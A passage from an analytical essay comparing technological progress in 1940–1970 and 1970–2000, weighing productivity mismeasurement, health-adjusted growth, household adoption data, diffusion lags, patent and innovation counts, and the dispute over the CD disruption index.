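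The error is substantial, but it changed too little during those thirty years to explain why measured growth rose and then fell. The data also begin in 1983, so they cannot show whether the error was smaller before 1970. Businesses also replaced one another's products before 1970, and if they did so at a similar pace, the error cancels out of the comparison.

Measurement has arguably become harder. The Economist's *The Trouble with GDP* (2017) notes that made-to-order services now dominate rich economies, which depend increasingly on the quality of experiences rather than the volume of goods. Still, a shift between sectors changes the average error slowly. If the error is one percentage point larger for services than for goods, and services' share of output rises by 20 percentage points, the average error grows by only 0.2 points. Errors in services that firms sell to each other matter even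 less, because a law firm's unmeasured output is also an unmeasured input for its clients.

Cleaner air, which the accounts leave out, is another gain that probably grew after 1970. Nordhaus made a similar correction for carbon dioxide, valuing each ton of emissions at $37. American emissions fell between 2005 and 2015, but counting the benefit raised annual output growth only from 1.385% to 1.394%. Removing the smoke and lead of the 1970s probably did more for people's health than cutting carbon dioxide, so the correction for that decade could be much larger.

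The timing of the slowdown is even harder to explain by mismeasurement. *Predicting Medium-Term TFP Growth in the United States* (Crafts and Mills, 2017) calculates average TFP growth over successive ten-year spans, adjusted for idle capacity. Growth was about 2.0% a year for spans that began in the 1960s and not much above 0.5% for those that began between the early 1970s and the late 1980s. It returned to 2.0% for spans that began in the mid-1990s, then fell below 0.5%. If true growth was steady, the error must have grown by about 1.5 percentage points in the 1970s, disappeared just as the internet spread, and come back a decade later. But digital products became more important throughout, so an error caused by them would have risen gradually.

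### Free digital goods and the slowdown after 2004

Most recent work on mismeasurement concerns the later slowdown, which followed the revival of 1996–2004. Two of the best-known studies, by David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf (2016) and by Chad Syverson (2017), do not test whether the slowdown after 1970 was real.

Byrne and his co-authors found that official indexes understated the fall in computer prices, but that this affected productivity growth more in 1995–2004 than afterwards, partly because the United States later made less of its own hardware. Correcting the error therefore makes the slowdown after 2004 slightly worse. An error in computer prices also affects TFP less than output, because it leads statisticians to undercount both the output of computer makers and the capital that other firms use.

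Syverson calculated that by the mid-2010s the slowdown was costing the United States roughly $3 trillion a year in output, far more than any published estimate of the uncounted benefits of the internet. Productivity had also slowed in dozens of countries, and the slowdown was no larger in those that made or used a lot of digital technology. Crafts and Mills cite both studies in support of the general view among specialists that this slowdown is not a measurement error, and Crafts (2018) reaches the same conclusion in *The productivity slowdown*. But *The Productivity Paradox* (Goldin, Koutroumpis and colleagues) lists mismeasurement among the causes, along with weak investment, imperfect competition and a growing reliance on intangible assets such as software and brands. Both views can be right if mismeasurement explains a small part of the slowdown.

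The economist Erik Brynjolfsson has made the strongest case that the missing benefits are large. In online experiments, he and two co-authors asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up various services. In 2017 the median answer for giving up all search engines was about $17,500 a year. Such answers show that free goods can be very valuable, but they don't measure growth unless researchers ask the same question about older goods. A family in 1970 might have wanted even more to give up running water, or television, which it also watched for free.

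Brynjolfsson and other co-authors later turned such answers into growth rates. They estimated that counting the benefits of Facebook would have added between 0.05 and 0.11 percentage points a year to American growth since its launch in 2004. Making up 1.3 points would take between 12 and 26 services as valuable as Facebook. As Gordon notes, Google was founded in 1998 and Wikipedia in 2001, so free digital goods can explain very little of a slowdown that began around 1973.

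Generative AI has added to the benefits that measured output leaves out. Avinash Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated in 2025 that Americans gained $97 billion from AI services in 2024 beyond what they paid for them, or about a third of 1% of American output. If that benefit built up over two years, leaving it out lowered measured growth by less than 0.2 percentage points a year.

### Did the statistics miss more before 1970?

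Gordon argues that official figures missed more progress before 1970 than after, so the true slowdown is larger than the measured one. He points to clean running water, waste disposal, indoor bathrooms and above all the fall in infant mortality, from 22% in 1890 to less than 1%. He adds that price indexes have improved. The consumer price index did not cover cars before 1936, but after the war statisticians carefully measured changes in the quality of new cars. The reviewer in Prospect found this case more persuasive than he had expected.

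The argument is stronger for the century before 1970 than for 1940–1970. The reviewer gives an infant mortality rate of 7.5% for 1922, so about two-thirds of the fall Gordon describes had happened by then. The improvement in car prices also came too early to matter, since the index covered cars both before and after 1970. Hedonic prices for computers are better evidence for Gordon, because they apply only to the later period.

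Longer life is probably the largest omission from the accounts. If people live twenty years longer but consume the same amount each year, the accounts show no gain. *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (Crafts 2016), a paper that checks the numbers in Gordon's book, added a value for lower mortality to output per person. By Gordon's account, this tripled the growth rate in both 1900–1929 and 1929–1950.

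Crafts first takes the fall in the death rate at each age and averages these falls across the population. He multiplies the result by the value of preventing one death, which he sets at 178.8 times output per person, or $9.2 million in 2012. He then adds the product to output per person in the final year and recalculates the growth rate. If one fewer person in every thousand dies each year, the gain is worth 0.001 × 178.8, or about 18% of output per person. Over thirty years that adds about 0.55 percentage points to annual growth.

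Crafts's two periods end in 1950, so they cover only the first decade of 1940–1970. The table applies a rough version of his method to later years, using age-adjusted death rates from the National Center for Health Statistics and life expectancy figures from the economic historian Richard Steckel.

| Period | Gain in life expectancy per decade | Fall in yearly deaths per 1,000 people | Addition to annual growth |
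|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1970 | 2.6 years | 5.6 | 2.3 points |
| 1950–1970 | 1.3 years | 2.2 | 1.7 points |
| 1970–2000 | 2.1 years (to 1998) | 3.5 | 1.6 points |

If the earlier period starts in 1940, health adds about 0.7 points a year more to it than to the later period, which supports Gordon. But that difference comes from the 1940s, when life expectancy rose by 5.3 years. If the earlier period starts in 1950 instead, health adds almost the same amount to both periods, and the slowdown is about as large as it was before counting health.

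These additions are equal to a large share of measured growth, but halving the value put on a life would reduce all three by nearly half. The method also gives the same value to preventing a baby's death as to preventing an 80-year-old's. Counting years of life saved instead would give more credit to periods when deaths fell mainly among children. The method also credits the whole fall in mortality to economic progress, including any part that came from changes such as less smoking.

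Crafts makes a similar correction for shorter working hours, valuing each hour no longer worked at 70% of output per hour. If hours per person fall by 10%, the extra leisure is worth about 8% of output per person. This raises his adjusted growth rate for 1929–1950 further. The correction belongs in a comparison of living standards, although Gordon counts it as evidence that TFP growth peaked in those years. When people work fewer hours, output and labour input both fall, and TFP already allows for both.

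## What changed in homes, transport and medicine, and how fast inventions spread

Most people who compare the two periods imagine moving someone from 1940 to 1970 and someone else from 1970 to 2000, and ask which would be more surprised, without looking at a price index. The reviewer in Prospect imagined people going back in time instead. He wrote that his grandmother, born around 1900, would have been lost in her girlhood home. During her adult life, flush toilets, electric light and central heating had spread from a quarter of the population or less to almost everyone. He thought he would miss fairly little in the home he grew up in, and his list of changes in his own lifetime starts with the microwave oven.

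The comparison has the same flaw as Nordmann's, because the grandmother's life includes four decades before 1940. The result also depends on where the traveller looks. A traveller from 1970 would recognise nearly everything in an American kitchen in 2000 but would not know what a web browser was for. Surprise is a poor guide to importance, since the traveller would notice a video recorder but could not see that fewer babies were dying.

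### American living conditions in three years

Household records give a firmer answer. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Housing Units* (2003) covers plumbing, and its *Selected Communications Media* (2003) covers telephones and television. The infant death rates come from *U.S. Infant Mortality, 1851/54* for 1940, Infoplease's *Infant Mortality Rates, 1950–2010* for 1970, and National Vital Statistics Reports' *Infant, neonatal, and postneonatal mortality rates by race and sex* (2003) for 2000. The other rows are approximate.

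| United States | 1940 | 1970 | 2000 | Larger change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homes with complete plumbing | 55% | 93% | 99% | 1940–1970 |
| Homes with a mechanical refrigerator | about 44% | nearly all | nearly all | 1940–1970 |
| Households with a telephone | 37% | 91% | 95% | 1940–1970 |
| Households with a television | almost none | 95% | 98% | 1940–1970 |
| Cruising speed of airliners | about 200 mph | about 570 mph | about 570 mph | 1940–1970 |
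| Energy use per person (1940 = 100) | 100 | about 175 | about 185 | 1940–1970 |
| Life expectancy at birth | 63 years | 71 years | 77 years | 1940–1970 |
| Homes with air conditioning | under 1% | about 36% | about 75% | Roughly equal |
| Corn yield, bushels per acre | 29 | 72 | 137 | Depends on the unit |
| Infant deaths per 1,000 births | 47.0 | 20.0 | 6.9 | Depends on the unit |
| Households with cable television | none | 7% | 68% | 1970–2000 |
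| Television households with a video recorder | none | none | 85% | 1970–2000 |
| Households with a computer | none | none | about 51% | 1970–2000 |
| Households with internet access | none | none | about 42% | 1970–2000 |

Seven rows favour the first period and four favour the second. The count means little, since adding dishwashers or mobile phones could change it. It also partly reflects a ceiling, because once 93% of homes have plumbing, the share can rise by only seven more points. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Historical Census of Housing Tables* defines complete plumbing as hot and cold piped water, a bath or shower, and a flush toilet. The share of homes without it fell by 85% in the first period and by 83% in the second, so the rate of progress was almost the same. But the first fall changed life in far more homes. In about ten states, roughly 70% or more of homes lacked complete plumbing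 in 1940, and a traveller from one of those states in 1940 would have found 1970 much stranger than a traveller from New York would.

Some rows can mislead. The method used for the telephone series changed in 1980, and a separate census question gives 87.0% for 1970 and 97.6% for 2000, which would make the 1970–2000 gain about 11 points instead of 4. Energy use per person stopped rising quickly partly because cars and appliances became more efficient, which is itself technical progress. Airliners flew no faster in 2000 than in 1970, but they carried about four times as many passengers.

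Corn yields rose by about 150% in the first period and 90% in the second, although the second gain was larger in bushels per acre. But a fungus damaged the 1970 crop, which made the first gain look smaller and the second look larger. If the 1969 yield of about 86 bushels per acre is used in place of the 1970 figure, the first period had the larger gain on both measures.

Infant mortality is the clearest case where absolute and percentage changes give different answers. The rate fell by 27 deaths per thousand births from 1940 to 1970 and by 13 from 1970 to 2000, but the average annual decline rose from 2.8% to 3.5%. Nearly two-thirds of the first period's improvement came in the 1940s, and progress was slow in the 1950s. In the 1970s the rate fell from 20.0 to 12.6, and Infoplease's figures show that almost all of this drop was in deaths during the first 28 days of life, which fits the spread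 of intensive care for newborns.

### Did progress narrow after 1970?

Gordon calls economic growth since 1970 both dazzling and disappointing. He argues this is because advances since then have mostly been in entertainment, communication, and the collection and processing of information, while progress slowed in food, clothing, housing, transport, health and working conditions.

The table largely supports him. All four rows that clearly favour 1970–2000 belong to his three favoured fields. Air conditioning is a partial exception in housing, and infant mortality is a more serious one in health. Prospect's reviewer adds that we should expect this pattern because some kinds of progress can happen only once. Replacing an outdoor toilet with an indoor one changes much more for a family than adding a second bathroom.

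Gordon also cites the economic historian Gregory Clark, who argues that service workers brought from the fourteenth century to the present could do many jobs in cooking, serving and cleaning with very little training. The example shows how little some work has changed, but Clark could have used it in 1940 or 1970, so it is not evidence that progress narrowed after 1970. More usefully, Clark notes that over 80% of corporate research and development spending is in industries that produce less than 5% of the economy's value added, so rapid progress there directly affects only a small part of the economy.

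One reply to Gordon is that the technologies that changed after 1970 affect a large share of people's time. Information is only one item on a list of human needs, but office workers spend most of their day handling it, and entertainment and communication fill much of people's free time. The number of hours affected doesn't show how much they improved, though, and the productivity figures suggest that the improvement at work was modest for most of the period.

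Soft Machines' *Institutions of innovation, ecologies of invention* accepts that growth slowed but argues that Gordon looks only at what consumers see. Each new phone or computer depends on inventions that few people have heard of, such as the integrated circuit, the CMOS design used in modern processors, and chemical and optical methods for printing ever smaller circuits. This criticism is fair, but it only partly strengthens the case for 1970–2000, because engineers invented the integrated circuit in 1958–1959 and CMOS in 1963.

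Medicine is a better counterexample. Doctors first scanned a patient with computed tomography in 1971, and researchers built the first magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner in 1977. Both let doctors see soft tissue that ordinary X-rays show poorly or not at all. Genetics also advanced quickly. Scaruffi (2018), in *A Look at the Evidence*, argues that most change since the Second World War has been gradual, but he makes an exception for this field. He lists two discoveries from the first period, the identification of DNA as the genetic material (1944) and its double-helix structure (1953). He lists five advances from the second, the first full genome of an organism (1977), a method for copying DNA (1983), automated sequencing (1987), gene therapy (1990) and a cloned sheep (1997). Few patients had benefited from gene therapy by 2000, however, so counting medical advances by their use would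 move much of this progress into the following decades.

### When does an invention count?

An invention can be dated by its discovery, its first sale or its wide use, and the choice can change which period it falls in. Researchers sent the first message over ARPANET, the American military research network that grew into the internet, in 1969. Companies began selling dial-up access to the public around 1989, and half of American households were online by 2001. The internet therefore belongs to the first period by discovery, the second by first sale, and neither by wide use. Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, date it to 1983, when ARPANET switched to the communication rules the internet still uses.

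Many of the gains of 1940–1970 came from older inventions. Scaruffi dates the telephone to 1876, the car to 1886, the aeroplane to 1903 and the washing machine to 1908 to argue that recent decades have produced little that is new. But 1940–1970 also looks poor by that standard, because television, which spread through American homes in the 1950s, was invented in the 1920s, and a jet aircraft first flew in 1939.

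Vaclav Smil, a scientist who writes on energy and the history of technology, makes the fullest case for dating technological change by when things were invented in *Creating the Twentieth Century*. He argues that the most important burst of innovation came between 1867 and 1914. In those years engineers developed electricity generation, electric lights and motors, the internal combustion engine, cheap steel and aluminium, the telephone and radio. Chemists learned to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, which later allowed farmers to grow far more food with synthetic fertiliser. On Smil's account, most of the twentieth century's progress came from improving and spreading these inventions. His case is strong for energy, transport and materials but weaker for medicine and electronics, since penicillin, the transistor and the discovery of DNA's structure all came after 1914.

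A technology can reasonably be dated by when it was invented or by when people adopted it, but mixing the two methods inflates the first period. A comparison that counts the telephone in 1940–1970 because people adopted it then shouldn't also count the transistor and ARPANET there because researchers invented them then. Dating by use puts plumbing, refrigerators, television and antibiotics in the first period, and computers, video recorders and mobile phones in the second. Dating by invention removes the telephone and television from the first period but adds the transistor, the integrated circuit and much of the groundwork for the internet. The first period probably comes out ahead either way.

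### How long inventions take to spread

Comin and Hobijn studied the gap between invention and adoption directly. They collected data on 15 technologies in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003, from steamships and railways to mobile phones and MRI scanners. Records rarely show when a country first adopted a technology, so they inferred the date from the shape of its usage curve. In simplified form, their equation is:

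log(use) = country's level + trend × year + c × log(years since adoption) + adjustment for income

The logarithm of years since adoption rises steeply at first and then flattens, so a country whose curve is still bending sharply probably adopted the technology recently. The economists fitted the equation to American data, then kept the American values for the trend and c and found the adoption year that best matched every other country's curve. For steam and motor ships, they estimated adoption in 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. The lags are 25, 80, 113 and 171 years, counted from the first American steamboat patent in 1788.

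The average lag between a technology's invention and its adoption was 47 years across all technologies and countries, and half of the lags were shorter than 35 years. The published version, Comin and Hobijn (2010), gives an average of 45. The lag was an average of 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented. This trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before the computer age. In an earlier paper, Comin and Hobijn reported that diffusion sped up markedly after the Second World War, which does not fit easily with the steady trend.

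The estimates are rough. The economists had enough data for 1,278 combinations of country and technology but discarded about a third of the results, mostly because those results put adoption more than ten years before invention. The sample also favours short lags for new technologies, because the data end in 2003 and a country needed more than ten years of figures to be included. A country that first went online in 1998 could not appear, so the internet's measured lag could hardly exceed ten years. This problem matters much less for technologies from before 1950, and lags shrank among those too.

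Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, applied a later version of the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries. Their average lag was 41 years. Grouping their results by date of invention allows a direct comparison of the two periods:

| Date of invention | Technologies | Median of average lags | Range |
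|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1900 | 12 | 58 years | 38–119 |
| 1900–1939 | 6 | 39 years | 28–48 |
| 1940–1969 | 5 | 14 years | 13–56 |
| 1970–1999 | 6 | 14 years | 6–37 |
| 2000 onwards | 2 | 4.5 years | 2–7 |

The typical lag fell substantially before 1970 but was the same for inventions from 1940–1969 and 1970–1999. Each group has only five or six technologies, so adding one could change the result, but these data provide no evidence that diffusion sped up between the two periods.

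The lags also depend on the chosen dates of invention. Fink and colleagues date the electric car from a General Motors prototype of 1973 and find an average lag of 37 years. But Scaruffi points out that an American company was making electric cars in 1907, which would lengthen the lag to 103 years. Fink and colleagues also date mobile phones from the first call on a portable handset in 1973, but date the later 2G, 3G and 4G networks from their commercial launch, which makes the lags for these newer technologies look shorter.

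This weakens the paper's most striking result, that lags fell by 5.7% with each later year of invention after 1990, compared with 0.9% before. The post-1990 group contains only those three mobile networks. The data also count everyone who lives within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone.

Figures for American homes are simpler and show less change. *Selected Communications Media* shows television rising from 9% of households in 1950 to 64.5% in 1955. Radio took twice as long to make about the same climb after 1925. Video recorders spread at almost exactly the same speed as television, from 10.7% of television households in 1984 to 64.6% in 1989. Cable television took 23 years, from 1973 to 1996, to go from 10% to 65%. A newer product therefore doesn't always spread faster, especially if it needs a cable laid to every street.

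### Outside the rich countries

Adoption data from outside the United States also support an objection to Gordon, that 1970–2000 may have brought the larger change for most of the world's people. Comin and Hobijn found that Hong Kong, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore had often adopted technologies invented before 1950 even later than countries in sub-Saharan Africa, but adopted later ones about as quickly as rich countries did. Income per person in the four economies grew by around 6% a year between 1960 and 1995. Between 1970 and 2000, South Koreans went through changes that had taken Americans much longer.

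Evidence on whether countries are converging in their use of technology is mixed. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that countries' levels of use converged three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones. But Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that although poor countries now get new technologies sooner, the gap between rich and poor countries in how widely they eventually use them has grown. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing countries use a technology about 53% as intensively as advanced ones do. In any case, the spread of existing technologies to poorer countries is catch-up, like Europe's postwar growth, so it affects living standards more than the pace of invention.

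### Faster spread with fewer large inventions

People can experience rapid change even when invention slows, if new technologies spread faster. Suppose one major technology is invented every ten years, and the first, from 1900, takes 40 years to reach a typical country, arriving in 1940. If lags shrink by 4.3 years per decade, as Comin and Hobijn found, the technology from 1910 arrives in late 1945 and the one from 1920 in 1951. Inventions ten years apart then arrive only 5.7 years apart, so about 75% more technologies reach users per decade than inventors produce. Even if the rate of invention were 43% lower, users would still see one arrival every ten years.

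This boost lasts only while lags keep shrinking, and they can't fall below zero. Once lags level off, new technologies reach users only as fast as people invent them, so users see a slowdown even if inventors are as productive as ever. That may have happened first in the richest countries, where lags were already short. Fink and colleagues find that for each year later a technology was invented, its lag was 0.7% shorter in advanced economies and 1.2% shorter in developing ones. The levelling off could explain part of the slowdown people noticed after 1970, though nobody has measured how much.

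Smaller inventions may also spread faster because they need less new infrastructure. Fink and colleagues note that the car needed roads, filling stations and repair shops as well as factories. A video recorder needed only a television, which 98% of American households owned by 1984. Comin and Hobijn found in their earlier paper that countries adopt a technology sooner if they already have its predecessor. Most of the first Americans to use the internet at home dialled in over telephone lines, which about 94% of households had by the mid-1990s.

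## Counts of inventions, patents and disruptive papers

Some researchers try to measure the pace of invention by counting inventions. Counts don't require a price index or household survey, and they can cover centuries. But researchers have to decide what qualifies as an invention, and most then divide the total by population or by the number of papers published. Dividing the total often changes which period ranks higher.

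### Huebner's peak in 1873

The physicist Jonathan Huebner reached the most startling result. Huebner (2005), in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, took 7,198 events since the mid-fifteenth century from a published chronology of science and technology. He divided each year's number by world population and fitted a bell-shaped curve to the results:

events per year per billion people = 15.11 × P^0.3078 × exp(−0.00001732 × (P^0.3078 × (year − 1832))²)

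Here P is world population in billions. The first part of the formula rises with population, and the second shrinks towards zero after 1832. Together they peak in 1873. Huebner concluded that technology had reached about 85% of its economic limit and would reach 95% in 2038.

With standard population figures, his formula gives an average of about 12.5 events a year per billion people in 1940–1970 and 8.4 in 1970–2000, a fall of a third. But world population grew from about 2.3 billion in 1940 to 6.1 billion in 2000, so the formula implies that total events rose from about 1,060 in the first period to 1,190 in the second. These numbers come from a smooth curve, not from the chronology, but they show that the same data can give a fall or a rise, depending on whether events are counted per person or in total.

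The total is the better guide to how fast technology changed, because a new vaccine works equally well however many people are alive. The number per person shows how hard it was for an average person to produce something new, which is how Huebner interpreted it. World population is a poor denominator even for that purpose because, as Huebner acknowledged, many of the people added after 1940 lived in poor countries with few laboratories. Dividing the same totals by the American population reduces the fall in the number per person from a third to a little over a fifth.

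Huebner answered that dividing by other quantities would make the decline steeper. American education spending per person, for example, grew about sixfold between 1950 and 2002. He is right, but that steeper decline is evidence that each invention takes more effort, not that there are fewer inventions.

Huebner's estimate of the limit is even weaker. A bell curve must fall towards zero after its peak, so fitting one to any series that has risen and then fallen will produce a limit. The physicist Ted Modis agreed with him that exponential growth could not last but, according to *A dark age of Innovation?* (2005), expected a long, slow decline mirroring the climb. Huebner accepted that the limit might lie in the human brain instead of the economy, and listed artificial intelligence among the inventions that could raise the rate again.

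### What lists and patent totals miss

A chronology also reflects the interests of the people who compile it. The one Huebner used has 37 separate entries for space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003. He argued that such entries inflate the recent count, so the true decline must be steeper.

The futurist John Smart, whom Yudkowsky lists among the advocates of accelerating change, thought the count understated recent innovation instead. In Arthur's *Entering a dark age of innovation* (2005), he replied that innovation increasingly happens inside machines, where people don't see it. A driver doesn't notice better engine software, and a historian is unlikely to give it an entry. Smart's point is plausible, but without a count of the hidden improvements, nobody can tell whether they outweigh 37 shuttle flights and similar entries. Historians also need time to recognise which recent inventions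 matter, so the last decades of any list are the least reliable.

Other lists give Huebner some support. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* reports a correlation of 0.865 between his index and the numbers in Charles Murray's *Human Accomplishment*, a separate inventory of achievements. But Murray's inventory stops at 1950, so it provides no evidence about the decades after 1970. Compilers of such lists also tend to rely on the same histories, so their lists agree partly because they draw on the same set of famous events.

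Huebner's second measure, American patents per head, does not depend on historians or on world population. It peaked in 1916. The figures in Bailey's *Creative Accounting* (2005) show that it fell by half between 1915 and 1985, then recovered to 75% of the peak by 1999. The recovery fits poorly with the idea that technology is close to its limit, but it is also weak evidence of a burst of invention, because American law changed. In 1980 the Supreme Court allowed a patent on a living bacterium, and in 1982 Congress set up a specialised appeals court that proved friendlier to patent holders. Inventors therefore had more reason to apply for patents, even if they were inventing at the same rate. A simple total also gives every patent equal weight, whether it covers a better bottle opener or the transistor.

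### Scoring patents by their words

Bryan Kelly, Dimitris Papanikolaou, Amit Seru and Matt Taddy tried to solve the weighting problem in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (2021). They reasoned that an important patent uses language that is rare in earlier patents but common in later ones. Their score is:

importance = similarity to patents of the next ten years ÷ similarity to patents of the previous five years

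Suppose a patent, two earlier patents and two later ones have four distinctive terms each. Each earlier patent shares one term with the first, and each later patent shares three. If every term has equal weight, the similarity is 0.25 for each earlier patent and 0.75 for each later one. The score is (0.75 + 0.75) ÷ (0.25 + 0.25), or 3. A patent that reworked a familiar device might share three terms with all four and score only 1. The full method gives more weight to terms that had been rare until then. Pictet, a Swiss financial group, applies a similar method to scientific papers as well as patents.

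Kelly and his co-authors classed the top tenth of patents as breakthroughs and counted them per head of the US population from 1840 on. They found three waves, led by electricity and transport in the 1880s, chemicals and electricity in the 1920s and 1930s, and computers and communications after 1980.

1970–2000 scores higher on this measure because 1940–1970 falls in the trough between the second and third waves. Total factor productivity gives the opposite result. The two results are compatible if breakthroughs take decades to spread. The wave of the 1920s and 1930s would then have contributed to the fast productivity growth that lasted until about 1970. The third wave fits this explanation less well, because the revival in productivity growth that began in 1996 lasted only a decade.

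The third wave may also be partly an effect of the method. When patenting is growing, later patents outnumber earlier ones, which raises the scores, so the economists subtract each year's average before choosing the breakthroughs. The index therefore cannot show whether the average patent became more or less important. It counts how many patents stand out, and that number tends to rise when people file more of them, as they did after the legal changes of the 1980s. Computing also produced an unusual amount of new vocabulary, and a patent that introduces a term that becomes widely used will score well even if the device is a modest improvement.

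### Counting technology books

For an indicator that did not depend on patents, the economist Michelle Alexopoulos used Library of Congress catalogue records to count new book titles on technology in *Read All about It!!* (2011). Publishers bring out manuals just before or after a product reaches the market, so a book count should date a technology closer to its first commercial use than a patent count does.

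She found that American employment, capital and TFP all rose after a jump in the number of titles, which is some evidence that the count picks up technologies that firms use. But the count runs from 1955 to 1997, so it covers only half of 1940–1970, and she used it to trace the effects of individual surges, not to rank long periods. It is also strongly biased towards products that need explaining. A popular spreadsheet program can prompt dozens of manuals, while an improvement inside a steel mill may prompt none.

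### How the CD index works

The most disputed count uses citations. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk published a study in *Nature* of whether each of 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents had displaced earlier work or built on it. Presumably, a paper has displaced its sources if later authors cite it without citing them, and has built on them if later authors cite both.

The CD index (for "consolidation–disruption") turns this idea into a number. For papers that appear in the five years after the one being scored:

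CD = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the scored paper but none of its references. B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. The index runs from −1, for a paper that purely consolidates, to +1, for one that purely disrupts.

Consider a paper from 1960 with two references. Over the next five years, ten papers cite at least one of the three. Five cite only the new paper, two cite it together with an older one, and three cite only the older ones. The index is (5 − 2) ÷ 10, or 0.3. Small changes in the records can move this score a long way:

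| Version of the example | F | B | R | CD index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete records | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Two later authors each add a reference to the older work | 3 | 4 | 3 | −0.1 |
| The database loses the scored paper's references | 7 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Park and his co-authors reported that the average index fell by around 90% between 1945 and 2010, to near zero. For social science papers, it fell from 0.52 to 0.04. Their patent series begins in 1980, so it does not cover 1940–1970.

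### Papers with missing references

The main objection is based on the last row of the table. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found that a bug in the plotting software had dropped 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents from the 2023 study's histograms. All had the maximum score of 1, and the study's averages still included them. Most of the patents had no recorded references. The same was true of almost all the papers with that score in SciSciNet, an open database. The critics used it because they could not get full access to Web of Science, the closed database behind the original study.

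The critics then checked the original documents for random samples of 100 such papers and 100 such patents, and found references in 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents. Old records are more likely to be incomplete, so the early averages contained more false scores of 1. When the critics removed the records that scored 1, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

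Only about 4.3% of the papers in the original data score 1, but they contribute 0.043 to an overall average of 0.040. The other papers must therefore average about zero, so the overall average is very sensitive to changes in the share of papers that score 1.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the critics' database was at fault. About a fifth of the works they could check in it were not research, including editorials, obituaries, 456 "For Dummies" guides and several dozen Dr. Seuss and Curious George books, none of which would be expected to cite earlier work. Of the critics' 100 sampled papers, 48 also appeared in Web of Science, and 45 of those had their references properly recorded there. This is a good reply about the sample of papers, but a weaker one about the sample of patents, which came from the same source that the original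 study used.

In their reply, Park and colleagues also reran the critics' statistical model on the original data, with a separate term for works that have no references. The index still fell, by 0.082 for papers between 1945 and 2010 and by 0.155 for patents between 1980 and 2010. With more than 22 million papers, even a trivial decline would be highly significant, so the size of the declines is more informative than the statistical significance that Park and colleagues stress. The adjusted decline is between a sixth and a quarter of the unadjusted decline in the 2023 study for papers, depending on the field, and roughly half for patents. The model also adjusts for other changes in citation habits, so missing references may not explain all of the difference.

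They argue that 0.082 is still large because it roughly equals the gap between an average paper and one that won a Nobel Prize. But the comparison could also mean that the index barely separates the greatest discoveries from routine work, since Nobel-winning papers score only 0.131 on a scale from −1 to 1.

The two sides also disagree about a test with shuffled citations. The critics found that the average index fell almost as much in a network with randomly shuffled citations as in the real one, which suggests that the decline has little to do with what scientists chose to cite. Park and his co-authors answered that the comparison is invalid because shuffling leaves R almost unchanged. With R removed from the formula, the index falls in the real network and stays flat in the shuffled one, but that flat line is almost guaranteed because nearly every paper in the shuffled network then scores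 close to 1.

### The exchange in 2026

*Nature* published the critique and the reply together on 12 August 2026, about three years after the critics submitted theirs. The critique's title had become more cautious, changing from calling the errors "the hidden drivers" of the decline in the 2024 version to saying that they "can partially drive" it. In a less cautious announcement, the critics' university (VUB, 2026) quoted Vincent Ginis, who led the research, as saying that almost the entire decline disappears, although he added that this does not show science becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, announced that his team had refuted the criticism.

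Outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute because Web of Science does not allow researchers to share its data. According to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, the critics say they reconstructed the original dataset and that their objection holds there too, while Funk says they reconstructed it improperly. Curry and Waltman (2026), in *Disruption eruption*, declined to take a side and blamed much of the confusion on the closed data and the journal's slowness. In late October, Curry (2026) wrote in *Meta Morsels 3* that the dispute was still not fully resolved, though he saw signs of a possible compromise.

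Reference lists have also grown longer over the decades, as Petersen and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*. Longer lists make it more likely that a later author will cite both a paper and its sources, as in the second row of the example, and this lowers the index even if research is as original as ever. For patents, Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023), in *Is There a Secular Decline in Disruptive Patents?*, attribute the measured decline to gaps in the citation data and changes in patent law. An earlier version, *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023), found that the number of highly disruptive patents had risen since 1980, especially in information technology.

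A more basic criticism is that the index may not measure breakthroughs at all. *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026) describes a paper by Jens Newig and thirteen co-authors, who argue that a high score in the social sciences often comes from relabelled ideas, missing citations or researchers in different subfields ignoring one another. They also argue that, because most knowledge is cumulative, a discipline can make good progress while its papers consistently score low.

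### A smaller share or a smaller number?

The original authors now rely heavily on the number of supporting studies. They and two colleagues compiled a list of 105, which *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents as consistent evidence of decline. Some of these studies don't use citation data. One examined the text of American patents and found that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010.

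The list is weaker evidence than its length suggests. Many of the studies start in 1970 or later, so they can't be used to compare the two periods. Others find the same decline in Japanese woodblock prints, Brazilian dance music and mobile phones. This has been taken as a sign that the pattern is real, but it could equally mean that early items in almost any collection look disruptive because the collection contains little for them to resemble. In the mobile phone study, all four manufacturers got their highest scores for their first product lines.

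The most useful study on the list measures both the share and the number of disruptive papers. Among the 41 million papers it covers, the share with a disruption score above zero fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020. Wu and colleagues report that the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same over those years. If journals publish 100 such papers among 1,000 one year and 100 among 10,000 decades later, the share falls from 10% to 1%. A falling average therefore doesn't mean that science produces fewer highly disruptive papers.

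The same distinction explains much of the disagreement between the counts:

| Measure | 1970–2000 compared with 1940–1970 |
|---|---|
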